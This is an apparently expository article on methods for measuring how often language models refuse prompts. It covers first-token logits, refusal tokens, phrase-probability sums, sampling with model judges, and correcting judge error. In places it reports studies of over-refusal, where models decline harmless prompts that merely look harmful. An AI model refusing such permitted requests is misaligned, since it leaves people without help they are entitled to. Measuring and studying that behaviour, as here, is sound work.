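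A larger problem is that compliant answers can begin with many different tokens. In the responses that Epifantsev and colleagues collected, the most common first token among Llama's non-refusals was "The", at 31.2%, followed by "To", at 28.2%. The audio study's compliance list includes "To" but not "The". Suppose that, for some prompt, the refusal list has a probability of 0.02, the compliance list 0.001 and "The" the remaining 0.979. The margin is log 20, or about 3.0, which converts to a refusal probability of 95%, although 98% of responses would begin with "The".

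The size of the margin also depends on the lists. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (Weng, He et al., 2026) uses the same kind of margin to study which parts of a model push it towards refusal. Among other things, it measures how much more a certain type of component, summed over all layers, raises the margin on harmful prompts than on harmless ones. For Qwen3-8B, just before the visible answer begins, this difference was 21.9 with three tokens in each list and 12.3 with eight. The broad pattern stayed the same when the lists changed, but margins calculated from different pairs of lists can't be compared.

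### Classifying the whole distribution

Choosing tokens by hand discards most of the information in the first-token distribution. In *Do Stop Me Now*, Kainan and Zychlinski (2025) instead represent each prompt by the first-token log-probabilities of the entire vocabulary. They collected about 3,000 chats in four classes: requests that a model should refuse, thanks, greetings and ordinary conversation. They use nearest-neighbor classification, which assigns a new chat a class based on the three labelled chats with the most similar first-token distributions.

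The classifier was at least 99.4% accurate on three small models. It reached 99.8% on two reasoning models, but only after the researchers inserted an empty reasoning section so that the next token belonged to the answer. For GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, they had only the 20 most probable tokens, and accuracy was still 97.4% and 97.9%, respectively. The F1 scores for the refusal class were 0.987 and 0.995. F1 combines the share of predicted refusals that were correct with the share of labelled refusals that the classifier found.

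These figures don't measure how well the method predicts refusals, because each label came from the prompt's source. Kainan and Zychlinski labelled every prompt from AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests, as a refusal, whether or not the model refused it. If a model answered some of them, a classifier that predicted "refusal" would still have been counted as correct. The same harmful request can also appear twice in the data, once alone and once at the end of a longer chat. Unless the train-test split keeps both copies together, the classifier may have been trained on a near-copy of a test prompt.

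Two observations suggest that the distribution contains information about the response itself. Some harmless prompts lay close to the refusals, and most of these were missing the text they referred to, such as a request to translate "the sentence below" with no sentence. The models couldn't do the task and apparently began their replies much as they would a refusal. The researchers also asked for a Black Forest cake recipe, with and without a system prompt that forbade giving it. The ban moved the distribution closer to the refusals, although the request was just as harmless. The researchers show this result for only one request per model and mention similar experiments without showing them.

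The approach removes the need to choose tokens, but every model needs its own labelled examples because vocabularies and typical responses differ. With three neighbors, the share of refusals among them can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, which is too coarse for a probability estimate. A classifier that outputs probabilities, trained on judged responses instead of prompt types, would be a better estimator.

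### Training a dedicated refusal token

Developers who train their own model can give it an unambiguous first token. In *Refusal Tokens*, Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on responses that began with one of two new tokens, [refuse] or [respond], depending on whether the response refused or complied. The refusal score is the probability of [refuse] at the first position. Ordinary phrases don't use this token, so a compliant opening such as "I'd be happy to" can no longer inflate the score.

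Jain and colleagues point out that the link between the token and an actual refusal is still not guaranteed. They tested the model on 1,379 prompts, 1,000 of which called for a refusal, and used Llama 3.1 70B as the judge:

| First token | Judged a refusal | Judged a response |
|---|---|---|
| [refuse] | 1,019 | 29 |
| [respond] | 46 | 277 |

So $r$ was 97.2% after [refuse] and 14.2% after [respond]. Of all these outputs, 76.4% began with [refuse], and the judge called 77.7% refusals. As in the invented example, the difference is small because two larger errors partly cancel, an overcount of 2.1 percentage points and an undercount of 3.4.

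Many of the 29 mismatches came from requests that treat the model as a person. When asked for its opinion on climate change, for example, the model produced the refusal token, wrote that it had no personal opinions and then summarized the scientific consensus. Jain and colleagues consider this reply appropriate, but whether it counts as a refusal depends on the judge.

If both values of $r$ were the same for every prompt, the refusal probability would be

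$$R(x) = 0.972\,p + 0.142\,(1-p)$$

where $p$ is the probability of [refuse]. A prompt with $p = 0$ would still lead to a refusal 14% of the time. The values surely vary between prompts, but the formula shows why a token probability near zero doesn't rule out refusals. On average, the model's predicted refusal rate differed from the observed frequency by 0.27. Recomputing the probabilities at temperature 2 reduced this to 0.23.

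The token also lets a developer adjust refusals after training by setting a threshold. With a threshold of 0.1, the system produces [refuse] whenever the token's probability is above 0.1, instead of sampling. A prompt with $p = 0.3$ would have a refusal probability of about 39% under the formula if the system sampled its first token, but about 97% with this threshold. Estimating the refusal probability from $p$ in such a system therefore requires knowing the threshold.

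### Building and testing a token set

For a model without a dedicated token, the decomposition shows which tokens belong in the set. Including a token adds $p(1-r)$ to the overcount, and leaving it out adds $p\,r$ to the undercount. The sum of the two errors is smallest when the set contains the tokens with $r$ above one half. In the invented example, "While" has $r = 0.5$, so it adds 0.03 to the overcount if included or 0.03 to the undercount if left out.

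Weng and colleagues offer a useful method for building the lists from data. They sorted generated responses from three models into refusals and compliance, counted the tokens in each group, and kept only tokens that appeared at least five times and were associated with the same group in at least 95% of 2,000 random resamples. They also removed every prompt that occurred in their later tests, which left 292 of about 400 responses per model. "I" was among the top three refusal tokens for all three models, and "Here" was among the top three for compliance. A first-token score needs counts from the first position only, but they counted the first eight tokens of each response, so their lists include fragments such as "'t" that rarely begin a response.

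A similar procedure for a first-token score would be:

1. Collect prompts like those that the score will be used on, including borderline and harmless ones. Split them into a building group and a test group, and keep reworded versions of a prompt in the same group.
2. Sample several responses to each building prompt with the deployment's template and settings. Have the judge label the full responses, and record the ID of each first token.
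3. For each token, estimate $r$ as $(n_R + 0.5)/(n + 1)$, where $n$ is the number of responses that begin with it and $n_R$ the number of those that are refusals. The added constants keep a token seen once from getting an estimate of exactly 0 or 1.
4. Put the tokens with estimates above one half in the set, and collect more responses for any common token with few examples. Treat versions with and without a leading space as separate tokens.
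5. Fix the set. Then compute the score for each test prompt, sample and judge new responses to it, and compare the average score with the share of refusals.
6. Report the overcount and undercount separately, and repeat the calculation for harmful, borderline and harmless prompts.

If 8 of 400 test responses begin with a token in the set but aren't refusals, the estimated overcount is 2%, with a standard error of 0.7 percentage points if the responses are independent. Responses to the same prompt usually resemble each other, so the real uncertainty is larger. Resampling whole prompts rather than individual responses accounts for this.

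The estimates from step 3 can also replace the all-or-nothing set. Each token's probability is multiplied by its estimated $r$, and the sum would be exactly 0.72 in the invented example if the estimates were right. This works on a new prompt only if $r$ is about the same there as on the building prompts. The estimates also depend on the mix of prompts. Those for "I" in the WMDP counts would have been far higher if refusals had been more common.

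Each new checkpoint needs at least the test in steps 5 and 6, because training can change both the usual openings and what follows them. If "I" begins most of the responses and leads to a refusal about half the time, no choice of first tokens will give an accurate score, because the words that distinguish "I can't" from "I can" come later. The estimate has to include those words.

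## Adding up the probabilities of refusal phrases

A phrase score is the probability that a response begins with any phrase on a list of refusal phrases, such as "I can't help" or "I'm sorry, but", so it accounts for words after the first. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* uses a phrase score with only one phrase on its list, "I can't".

### Scoring one phrase and a set

A single run of the model can score a phrase. The input is the rendered prompt, ending with the marker that opens the assistant's turn, followed by the phrase's tokens. The model predicts the next token at every position, so the run gives the log-probability of each phrase token given all the text before it, starting with the prediction at the last position of the prompt. Exponentiating the sum of these log-probabilities gives the phrase's probability. If "I" has probability 0.80 and "cannot" has probability 0.50 after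 it, the phrase "I cannot" has probability 0.40. The method requires an interface that returns log-probabilities for text the caller supplies, not just for text the model generates.

For a set $F$ of phrases with log-probabilities $\ell_f$, the total probability $S_F$ is

$$\log S_F(x) = m + \log \sum_{f \in F} e^{\ell_f - m}, \qquad m = \max_{f \in F} \ell_f$$

This is the log-sum-exp formula. Subtracting the largest log-probability, $m$, first prevents numerical underflow. For example, two phrases with probabilities 0.40 and 0.20 have log-probabilities of −0.916 and −1.609. The formula gives −0.511, which is the log of their total probability, 0.60.

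The probabilities of refusal phrases can be added only if no phrase in the set begins with another. If "I cannot" has probability 0.40 and "I cannot help" has 0.25, the total is 0.40, not 0.65, because every response that begins with "I cannot help" also begins with "I cannot". The longer phrase should be removed from the list. The check should compare token IDs, not letters. "Not possible" begins with the letters of "No", but if "Not" is a single token, no response can begin with both token sequences, so both phrases can stay.

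Dividing a phrase's log-probability by its number of tokens, a common way to compare texts of different lengths, gives a number that no longer represents the phrase's probability. If "I cannot" has two tokens and a probability of 0.40, its average log-probability corresponds to 0.63 per token. If "I cannot help with that" has five tokens and a probability of 0.20, its average corresponds to 0.72. The longer phrase scores higher than the shorter phrase it begins with, and the two scores add up to more than 1.

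The average log-probability per token is useful for measuring how predictable a text is. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) reports that correct answers from Qwen3-1.7B averaged about −0.10 per token, which corresponds to a per-token probability of about 0.90. But a 20-token answer with that average has a probability of only $e^{-2}$, or 13.5%.

### Spelling and tokenization

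A program that searches finished responses for refusal phrases can ignore most spelling differences. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025), a study of false refusals, converts each response to lowercase and strips leading whitespace before comparing it with a list of phrases. The list still needs separate entries for "i'm sorry" and "i am sorry", and for "i cannot" and "i can't".

Phrase scoring needs many more entries, because the model assigns a separate probability to each version of a phrase. "I'm sorry" can have a straight or curly apostrophe, or become "I am sorry", and any of the three can follow a newline, which makes six token sequences. If the model assigns 0.45 to the straight-apostrophe version and 0.30 to the curly one, a list with only the straight version misses 40% of their combined probability.

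A tokenizer normally splits "can't" in one fixed way, but a model can also generate the same text from smaller tokens. The phrase score leaves out these other sequences, which usually have little probability. Ending a phrase with a space is a more common mistake. In most vocabularies the space is part of the next word's token, so a separate space token after "I cannot" is very improbable and makes the phrase's score very low.

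### What the total measures

The total is exactly the probability that a response begins with one of the listed token sequences. Two further numbers connect it to the refusal probability $R(x)$. Let $r_F$ be the share of responses with a listed opening that are refusals, and let the coverage $c_F$ be the share of refusals that have a listed opening. The probability of a refusal with a listed opening is then both $S_F\, r_F$ and $R\, c_F$, so

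$$R(x) = \frac{S_F(x)\; r_F(x)}{c_F(x)}$$

If every continuation of the listed phrases is a refusal, $r_F$ is 1 and the total is a lower bound on $R$. If some continuations turn into answers, the total may exceed $R$. Longer phrases usually bring $r_F$ closer to 1 but cover fewer refusals.

Kazei forced Qwen3-1.7B to start its responses like refusals, typically with "As", on factual questions it would otherwise have answered wrongly. Only about a third of these responses ended up as refusals, as judged by the same model, so a listed opening would have been a poor sign of refusal in this experiment. $r_F$ should be higher for longer phrases that the model samples on its own, because these openings were forced and "As" is very short.

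### A phrase list for tracking fine-tuning

Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, tracked over-refusal during training by adding up the chain-rule probabilities of a predefined list of phrases, including "No,", "I cannot", "My apologies", "It is not ethical" and "I am an AI language model". They call this sum the total probability of the refusal responses. However, most of the phrases are openings, and the formula has no separate factor for the end of the response, so the sum is the probability that a response starts with one of the listed phrases.

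The list contains both "I'm not able" and "I'm not able to provide you with", so adding every entry, as the formula specifies, counts the longer phrase twice. The error is at most that phrase's probability and is probably small. A bigger problem for harmless prompts is that some entries can begin a good answer. "No," may correctly answer a yes-or-no question, and "It is illegal" a question about the law.

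Lu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on 20,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 harmful requests paired with refusals written by GPT-4o. During the early and middle stages of training, the phrase total reached about 10% even for ordinary prompts, such as a question about what happens when a hurricane forms. They generated text with greedy decoding, which would normally not produce a refusal that has a probability of only 10%, so counting refusals in the generated text could have missed this side effect of training.

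They then compared two training methods on 250 harmless prompts that look harmful, 300 harmful prompts and 300 ordinary ones. Standard fine-tuning sharply raised the total probability of the refusal phrases for all three groups. When an extra stage first trained the model to represent harmful and harmful-looking prompts differently, the total rose only for the harmful ones. Adding up the probabilities of a fixed list of phrases is a good way to compare versions of a model, as long as the list matches the refusals GPT-4o wrote for the training data.

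A total of 10% means that, at temperature 1, one response in ten would begin with a listed phrase. Lu and colleagues also treat the total as an indirect sign of how refusals rank among the possible responses, but a sum can't show this, because 10% could come from one phrase at 10% or from twenty phrases at 0.5% each.

### How refusals are worded

A short list works well for a model that refuses with a fixed formula. Among the responses that Li and colleagues collected, GPT-4o gave no reason in 144 refusals, and 72% of these were identical: "I'm sorry, I can't assist with that request." Other models vary more, as the shares of each model's refusals with four features show:

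| Model | Apology | Lead-in before the refusal | No direct refusal | No reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94% | 1% | 10% | 92% |
| GPT-5.3 | 4% | 0% | 2% | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 40% | 12% | 20% | 1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1% | 1% | 1% | 4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4% | 13% | 5% | 5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 0% | 2% | 77% |
| Qwen3-8B | 14% | 7% | 31% | 7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 61% | 5% | 22% | 18% |

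These labels describe whole responses, so an apology may not come first. Even so, the two Qwen models differ enough that a list built for one could fail on the other. When a response starts with a lead-in, such as pointing out a problem with the request, the refusal phrase comes later. Responses with no direct refusal either use softer words, such as "I do not condone", or only imply the refusal. Almost a third of Qwen3-8B's refusals had no direct refusal, and a list of phrases like "I can't" would miss most of them.

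The wording of a refusal also depends on the reason given. Across all 16 models, the stated reason in 70% of refusals was that the request was harmful, illegal or otherwise wrong. Only 6% cited the model's own rules, with phrases such as "My guidelines won't allow me". Gemini 2.5 Pro referred to its role or its status as an AI in 68% of its refusals, which other models rarely did. 55% of refusals included an offer to help with something else, so the phrase list may need an entry like "What I can do instead is" to catch responses that start with such an offer.

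Professions of ignorance are especially varied. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026), a paper on making models forget specific knowledge, lists more than twenty ways of saying "I don't know". Many begin with "I", but others begin with "That's beyond", "My resources" or "Unfortunately", and one begins by praising the question. Because these are templates rather than sampled responses, they don't show how often a model uses each wording. Whether a profession of ignorance counts as a refusal depends on the judge. *Cannot or Should Not?* (2024) divides refusals into those where the model should not do the task and those where it cannot, for example because it lacks the information.

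Each language needs its own phrases, because an English list gives a Spanish refusal a score close to zero. Translating the list may not be enough, because the word that marks a refusal can come later in another language. "I can't help you with that" differs from an offer to help at the second word, but the German equivalent, "Ich kann dir dabei nicht helfen", shares its first four words with the offer "Ich kann dir dabei helfen". A listed German phrase therefore has to continue as far as "nicht" to tell them apart.

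Some refusals contain no stock phrase. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) fine-tuned four base models on ordinary instructions plus 256 safety examples. In one version, the safety examples contained a refusal statement followed by a reason, and in another they contained only the reason. Both versions of Llama-3.1-8B complied with 2% of the harmful requests in AdvBench. On harmless prompts that look harmful, the version trained only on reasons complied 71% of the time, compared with 39% for the version trained on both.

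One of the model's refusals begins, "It is highly illegal and dangerous." A list of apologies and "I cannot" phrases would give a model that refuses this way a score near zero on harmful requests, although it refuses almost all of them. If a refusal opens with a reason that first names the requested act, the opening changes with every prompt, so no fixed list can cover it. The experiments were small and used base models, but the results give developers a reason to train models not to use the phrases that a list depends on.

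### Safe-completions

OpenAI's safe-completion training also reduces the use of stock refusals. Yuan and colleagues describe a reward equal to a safety score multiplied by a helpfulness score, each between 0 and 1. A response can be helpful by doing the task or by offering useful alternatives. For example, using invented scores, a flat refusal with a safety of 1 and a helpfulness of 0.1 gets a reward of 0.1, while an equally safe refusal with good alternatives and a helpfulness of 0.6 gets 0.6. The model therefore has an incentive to write something specific to the request.

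In an experiment where two models differed only in their safety training, the average helpfulness of safe responses to malicious prompts was more than one point higher with safe-completions, on a four-point scale where a flat refusal gets the lowest score. Li and colleagues' data fit this result. GPT-4o carried out a safer alternative in 7% of its refusals, GPT-5 in 66% and GPT-5.3 in 39%, though these models differ in much more than their safety training.

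Such responses can make a phrase score overstate or understate refusal. Yuan and colleagues show GPT-5 declining to give "detailed, actionable instructions" and then listing relevant standards and other ways it could help. The response opens with "Sorry—I can't help with", much like a flat refusal, so a phrase score does not distinguish the two. A safe-completion can also start with general information and contain no refusal phrase.

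The trend extends beyond OpenAI. According to *ALTSTEER* (2026), a growing body of training research encourages explanations and safer alternatives instead of bare refusals. That paper's method keeps the refusal but changes what comes with it, so a phrase list might still work there.

### Growing a list and measuring its coverage

A list built from a model's own refusals is safer than one copied from another paper. One procedure is:

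1. Split the prompts into a building group and a test group, as for a refusal token set. Sample several responses to each prompt and have the judge label them.
2. Arrange the building responses in a tree, with one branch for each first token, then each second token, and so on. Count the refusals and other responses on every branch.
3. Follow each branch until it has at least 20 responses and at least 95% of them are refusals. Add the tokens up to that point as a phrase and go no further along that branch, so that no phrase on the list begins with another.
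4. On the test group, calculate the coverage and the share of responses with a listed opening that are refusals. Report both numbers by type of prompt and by language.
5. Read the refusals that the list missed and add phrases for them. Then measure coverage again on new prompts, because the old test group has now influenced the list.

Epifantsev and colleagues also took their refusal tokens from the most frequent openings of the models' own refusals. These were "I cannot" and "I can't" for both models, plus "As a language model" for Qwen3-8B.

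The Good–Turing rule gives a rough estimate of the chance that the next refusal will have an opening not yet in the sample. The estimate is the share of sampled refusals whose opening appears only once. If 30 of 500 refusals have a unique five-token opening, about 6% of new refusals should have an opening that isn't in the sample.

Coverage can also be used to correct the total for refusals with unlisted openings. Suppose 300 of 400 test refusals have a listed opening, so coverage is 75%, with a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points if the responses are independent. If 95% of responses with a listed opening are refusals, and the listed openings have a total probability of 0.60 on a new prompt, the estimated refusal probability is 0.60 × 0.95 / 0.75 = 0.76. This works only if both percentages hold for the new prompt, which is doubtful when refusal wording depends on the topic.

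### Expanding the most probable openings

A method can also use the model's own probabilities to find which openings matter for a particular prompt, without a prepared list. It builds a tree by repeatedly extending the most probable opening whose meaning is still unclear. Each extension takes one more pass through the model.

Suppose the first token is "I" with probability 0.80, "Here" with 0.12 and something else with 0.08. "Here" signals compliance, so the refusal probability is at most 0.88. Extending "I" gives "I can't" a probability of 0.48, "I'm" 0.24, "I can" 0.064 and other continuations 0.016. If "I can't" always leads to a refusal and "I can" never does, the refusal probability is between 0.48 and 0.816. Extending "I'm" then gives "I'm sorry" 0.216, "I'm happy" 0.012 and other continuations 0.012. If "I'm sorry" counts as a refusal and "I'm happy" as compliance, the refusal probability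 is between 0.696 and 0.804 after three passes.

Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the 0.08 probability on other first tokens. If that probability is spread over hundreds of tokens, narrowing the range further takes hundreds of passes. The bounds also depend on the labels. If only 90% of responses beginning with "I can't" were refusals, the lower bound would be too high by 0.048.

### Phrases anywhere in the response

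Lists and trees of openings can't detect a refusal that comes after a long lead-in. *Predictive Querying for Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (Boyd, Showalter and colleagues, 2022) presents methods for estimating the probability of events anywhere in a continuation. These methods can estimate when a given token will first appear, or how likely a token from one group is to appear before any token from a second group. For refusals, one group could contain "cannot" and "unable", and the other could contain words that typically start an answer.

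Exact calculation is impractical even over short distances. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so about $10^{14}$ different paths lead to a given token appearing for the first time at the fourth position. Boyd and colleagues instead sample paths on which the event is certain to happen. At each position $k$, their method removes the tokens that the query doesn't allow, rescales the rest and draws one. If $a_k$ is the total probability that the model originally gave to the allowed tokens, the estimate from $M$ sampled paths of length $K$ is

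$$\hat{P} = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} \prod_{k=1}^{K} a_k^{(m)}$$

To find the probability that "cannot" first appears as the third token, for example, the method excludes "cannot" from the first two positions and requires it at the third. If the model gives "cannot" probabilities of 0.01, 0.30 and 0.20 at these positions along one sampled path, that path contributes 0.99 × 0.70 × 0.20 = 0.139. Ordinary sampling would record only whether the event happened. For a phrase of several tokens, such as "I cannot", the allowed tokens must depend on the previous ones, so that the method excludes "cannot" only after "I".

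Boyd and colleagues compared this method with beam search, which keeps the most probable branches and, like a tree of openings, gives a lower bound. They tested both methods on GPT-2 for events up to four tokens ahead, with up to about a thousand model calls each. At four tokens ahead and the maximum number of calls, the median relative error was 82% for beam search and 13% for sampling. A hybrid that adds up the most probable branches exactly and samples from the rest did better than either method on four smaller datasets, such as records of app use.

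Beam search was less accurate when the model spread its probability over many continuations. A strongly tuned model's probability is usually much more concentrated in refusal openings, so a tree should work well for the first few tokens, with sampling for the rest. But Boyd and colleagues didn't test chat models, and their method's advantage over ordinary sampling shrank as they looked further ahead, from 4 to 15 tokens. For a refusal that comes 200 tokens into a response, it may be little better than generating full responses.

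A phrase is also weaker evidence of refusal in the middle of a response than at the start. "I cannot stress this enough" can appear in a helpful answer, and a query for "I cannot" would count it as a refusal.

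## Sampling responses and checking the shortcuts against them

Sampling full responses removes the need to guess how an opening will continue, because the judge reads the finished text. But the estimate has random error, includes any mistakes the judge makes, and takes far more computation. Researchers check first-token and phrase scores against sampled refusal rates, so an error in the sampled rate can look like an error in the score.

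### Drawing and counting responses

The procedure for one prompt is:

1. Fix the prompt, chat template, system prompt, model version and decoding settings. Set the length limit high enough for responses to finish.
2. Choose the number of responses, $n$, in advance, because stopping as soon as the result looks convincing biases the estimate. Draw each response in a new conversation with a new random seed.
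3. Have the judge label every response according to written rules. Count blocked, unfinished and unclear responses separately.
4. Report the share of refusals together with $n$ and a confidence interval.

*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) sampled 8 responses to each of 461 prompts from each of two models. Claude Opus 4.7 labelled all 7,376 responses as "comply", "refuse" or "ambiguous". Written rules settled the difficult cases. For example, a harmful answer without its usable details counted as a refusal, and a request for missing text counted as ambiguous. The researchers first tried Claude on 100 responses and checked the reasons it gave for its labels.

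With eight responses per prompt, the standard error for a single prompt is about 18 percentage points if the true rate is 50%. The standard error of the average over all 461 prompts is at most 0.8 points. A few responses per prompt are therefore enough to estimate the average for a fixed set of prompts, but not the refusal probability of any one of them.

For a single prompt, the Wilson interval is a good choice:

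$$\frac{\hat R + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat R(1-\hat R)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here $\hat R$ is the sampled refusal rate, and $z$ is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The more familiar interval, $\hat R$ plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, has zero width when all the responses are refusals or none are, even though the true rate is still uncertain.

With 73 refusals in 100 responses, the Wilson interval runs from 0.64 to 0.81. The invented model in the five-token example had a refusal probability of 0.72 and a first-token score of 0.75. Both values are well inside the interval, so 100 responses are too few to detect the score's error. About 900 responses would reduce the standard error to 1.5 points, half the gap between the two values. Measuring a three-point difference between two checkpoints with the same precision takes about 1,700 responses from each, because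 both rates have sampling error.

If none of 100 responses complies, the compliance probability could still be about 3%. When the compliance probability is $c$, the chance of getting no compliant response in 100 draws is $(1-c)^{100}$. This falls to 5% when $c$ is 0.0295, so 2.95% is the one-sided 95% upper limit. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 responses with no compliant ones. Plain sampling becomes impractical for rarer events. Angell and colleagues found that some queries produced a harmful output only after 10,000 or more draws.

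### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

Larger samples don't reduce the judge's errors. Two numbers describe these errors. The sensitivity, $q_1$, is the share of actual refusals that the judge labels as refusals, and the specificity, $q_0$, is the share of other responses that it correctly labels as something else. If the true refusal rate is $R$, the judge on average reports

$$p = q_1 R + (1 - q_0)(1 - R)$$

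Solving for $R$ gives the correction:

$$R = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for language-model judges.

*A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) reports measured error rates for a judge fine-tuned for SORRY-Bench, a refusal benchmark. Two people labelled 200 responses from 32 models, and their consensus included 94 refusals. The judge correctly classified 92.6% of the refusals and 87.7% of the other responses. If a model's true refusal rate were 72%, this judge would give a rate of 0.926 × 0.72 + 0.123 × 0.28 = 70.1% on average, and the formula would correct that to 72%.

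The correction adds uncertainty, because people have to estimate the sensitivity and specificity from a limited number of labelled responses. With $m_1$ labelled refusals and $m_0$ other labelled responses, Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected rate as approximately

$$\frac{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-R)^2\,\dfrac{q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0} + R^2\,\dfrac{q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}}{(q_0+q_1-1)^2}$$

With 900 sampled responses and the SORRY-Bench judge's figures, the standard error of the corrected rate is 3.3 percentage points, compared with 1.5 for a perfect judge. Even an unlimited number of sampled responses would reduce it only to 2.7 points, and only labelling more responses by hand could reduce it further. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling a small pilot set first, then devoting most of the remaining effort to the class that adds more uncertainty. In this example, that class is refusals,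 which account for more than four fifths of the variance that sampling can't remove.

Judge errors matter most for rare events. Suppose a judge recognizes all compliance but mislabels 1% of refusals as compliance. If the true compliance probability is 0.1%, the measured rate will be about 1.1%, eleven times the true value. Correcting for the judge's error rate hardly helps, because estimating that rate from even 1,000 hand-labelled refusals would leave a standard error of 0.3 percentage points, three times the true compliance probability.

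It is more useful to have people read every response that the judge labels as compliance. The judge would label about 110 of 10,000 responses this way, and about 10 of those would be real compliance. This removes the false alarms but doesn't find compliance that the judge missed.

The correction also assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rates on new responses as on the labelled ones. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) repeats a warning from epidemiology against applying the formula indiscriminately. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which uses the correction for a judge that compares peer reviewers' comments, lists constant error rates among its assumptions. It calculates confidence intervals by resampling whole papers 10,000 times and drawing new values for the judge's sensitivity and specificity each time. The same method works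 for refusals if whole prompts are resampled instead of papers.

### Keyword lists and model judges

The simplest judge is a list of phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot". In *A Blind Spot in Alignment*, a list of 31 phrases classified 77.5% of the 200 responses correctly, compared with 90.0% for the SORRY-Bench judge. The list mislabelled 4 of the 106 responses that weren't refusals, but it missed 41 of the 94 refusals, mostly because they used indirect language. The true refusal rate in this sample was 47%, compared with 28.5% according to the list and 50% according to the SORRY-Bench judge.

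A smaller test in *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) supports the same conclusion. On 50 hand-labelled responses, half of them refusals, a phrase list found 36% of the refusals (95% interval 20% to 55%), and a Llama Guard safety classifier found 84% (65% to 94%). The intervals don't overlap, even with so few labels. But the list labelled all the compliant responses correctly, while the classifier mislabelled 12% of them.

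The gap was smaller on XSTest, a test of false refusals. According to *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), the WildGuard classifier matched human labels 96.3% of the time and a phrase list 90.0%. These figures leave out responses on which the three annotators disagreed, which are probably the hardest to classify. Any two annotators agreed on 89.7% to 95.3% of responses, so part of a judge's apparent error comes from the definition of a refusal. On broader test prompts, the model judge that Li and colleagues used matched human labels on 95 of 100 responses.

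*Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) still uses a phrase list to measure over-refusal, on the grounds that earlier researchers had validated the method on XSTest against human labels and that its results are easier to reproduce than those of a proprietary judge. On fine-tuned Gemma models, LlamaGuard-3 usually gave lower over-refusal rates than the list. LlamaGuard-3 is designed to detect harmful content, and a refusal of a harmless request isn't harmful, so its lower rates don't show that the list was more accurate. On the base model, however, which doesn't reliably use stock refusals, the over-refusal rate was 0.4% by the list and 3.2% by LlamaGuard-3.

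On newer models, a phrase list can overcount or undercount refusals. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) sampled one response to each of several thousand public test prompts and counted a refusal only if two judges from different model families agreed. A list of refusal openings put GPT-5 mini's refusal rate at 32.8%, but the judges put it at 20.9%, because the model often opened with a refusal phrase and then answered. For Claude Opus 5, the list gave 7.0% and the judges 11.5%, because this model worded its refusals conversationally. Requiring both judges to agree tends to lower the count, so GPT-5 mini's true rate may be somewhat above 20.9%.

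These two models also show why a judge's error rates shouldn't be carried over from one model to another. Correcting the list's results with the sensitivity and specificity from *A Blind Spot in Alignment* would change GPT-5 mini's rate from 32.8% to 55% and Claude Opus 5's from 7.0% to 6%, moving both further from the judges' figures. The two studies used different phrase lists, which may partly explain the failure, but no single correction could match the judges by lowering GPT-5 mini's rate by a third and raising Claude Opus 5's by more than half.

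### Sampled rates against first-token logits

Sampling noise inflates the apparent error when scores are compared with sampled rates prompt by prompt. With $n = 10$ responses per prompt and a true rate of 50%, the sampled rate $\hat R$ is typically off by 16 points, so even a perfect score would appear to have an error of that size. To correct for this, one can calculate $\hat R(1-\hat R)/(n-1)$ for each prompt and subtract the average of these values from the mean squared difference between score and sampled rate. If the mean squared difference is 0.0225 and the average is 0.0125, the remaining 0.01 corresponds to a typical error of 10 points in the score.

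One of the few direct comparisons has a different purpose. Hu, Piet and colleagues (2024), in *Toxicity Detection for Free*, wanted to detect toxic prompts from the model's own refusal tendency. They took 100 benign and 100 toxic prompts from ToxicChat, a collection of real user prompts, and sampled 100 responses to each from Llama 2. They counted a response as a refusal if it began with one of several keywords, and estimated the refusal rate from 1, 10 or all 100 responses. They compared these rates with the logits of three possible first tokens. All values in the table are percentages:

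| Measure | Best accuracy | AUPRC | Toxic prompts found at 10% false positives | At 1% | At 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate, 1 response | 78.0 | 71.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Refusal rate, 10 responses | 81.0 | 77.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Refusal rate, 100 responses | 80.5 | 79.3 | 50.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| "Sorry" logit | 81.0 | 76.5 | 30.0 | 9.0 | 5.0 |
| "Cannot" logit | 75.5 | 79.3 | 45.0 | 13.0 | 10.0 |
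| "I" logit | 78.5 | 83.8 | 47.0 | 31.0 | 24.0 |

AUPRC, the area under the precision–recall curve, summarizes how well a measure ranks toxic prompts above benign ones. Random ranking would give about 50% on this balanced set.

The "I" logit has a higher AUPRC than the refusal rate from 100 responses and takes about a hundredth of the generation compute or less. But the scores in the table measure how well each method detects toxic prompts, not how accurately it estimates a refusal probability. If Llama 2 refuses a benign prompt every time, a refusal rate of 100% is a correct estimate but counts as a false positive here. The zeros in the 1% column mean that at least two benign prompts got 100 refusals in 100 responses. A detector based on the sampled rate therefore can't flag any toxic prompts without also flagging those benign ones. Logits have no such ties, so they can still rank prompts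 that the model almost always refuses.

The last column has little meaning because one false positive among 100 benign prompts is a rate of 1%. A limit of 0.1% therefore allows no false positives in this sample, but the true rate could still be as high as 3%.

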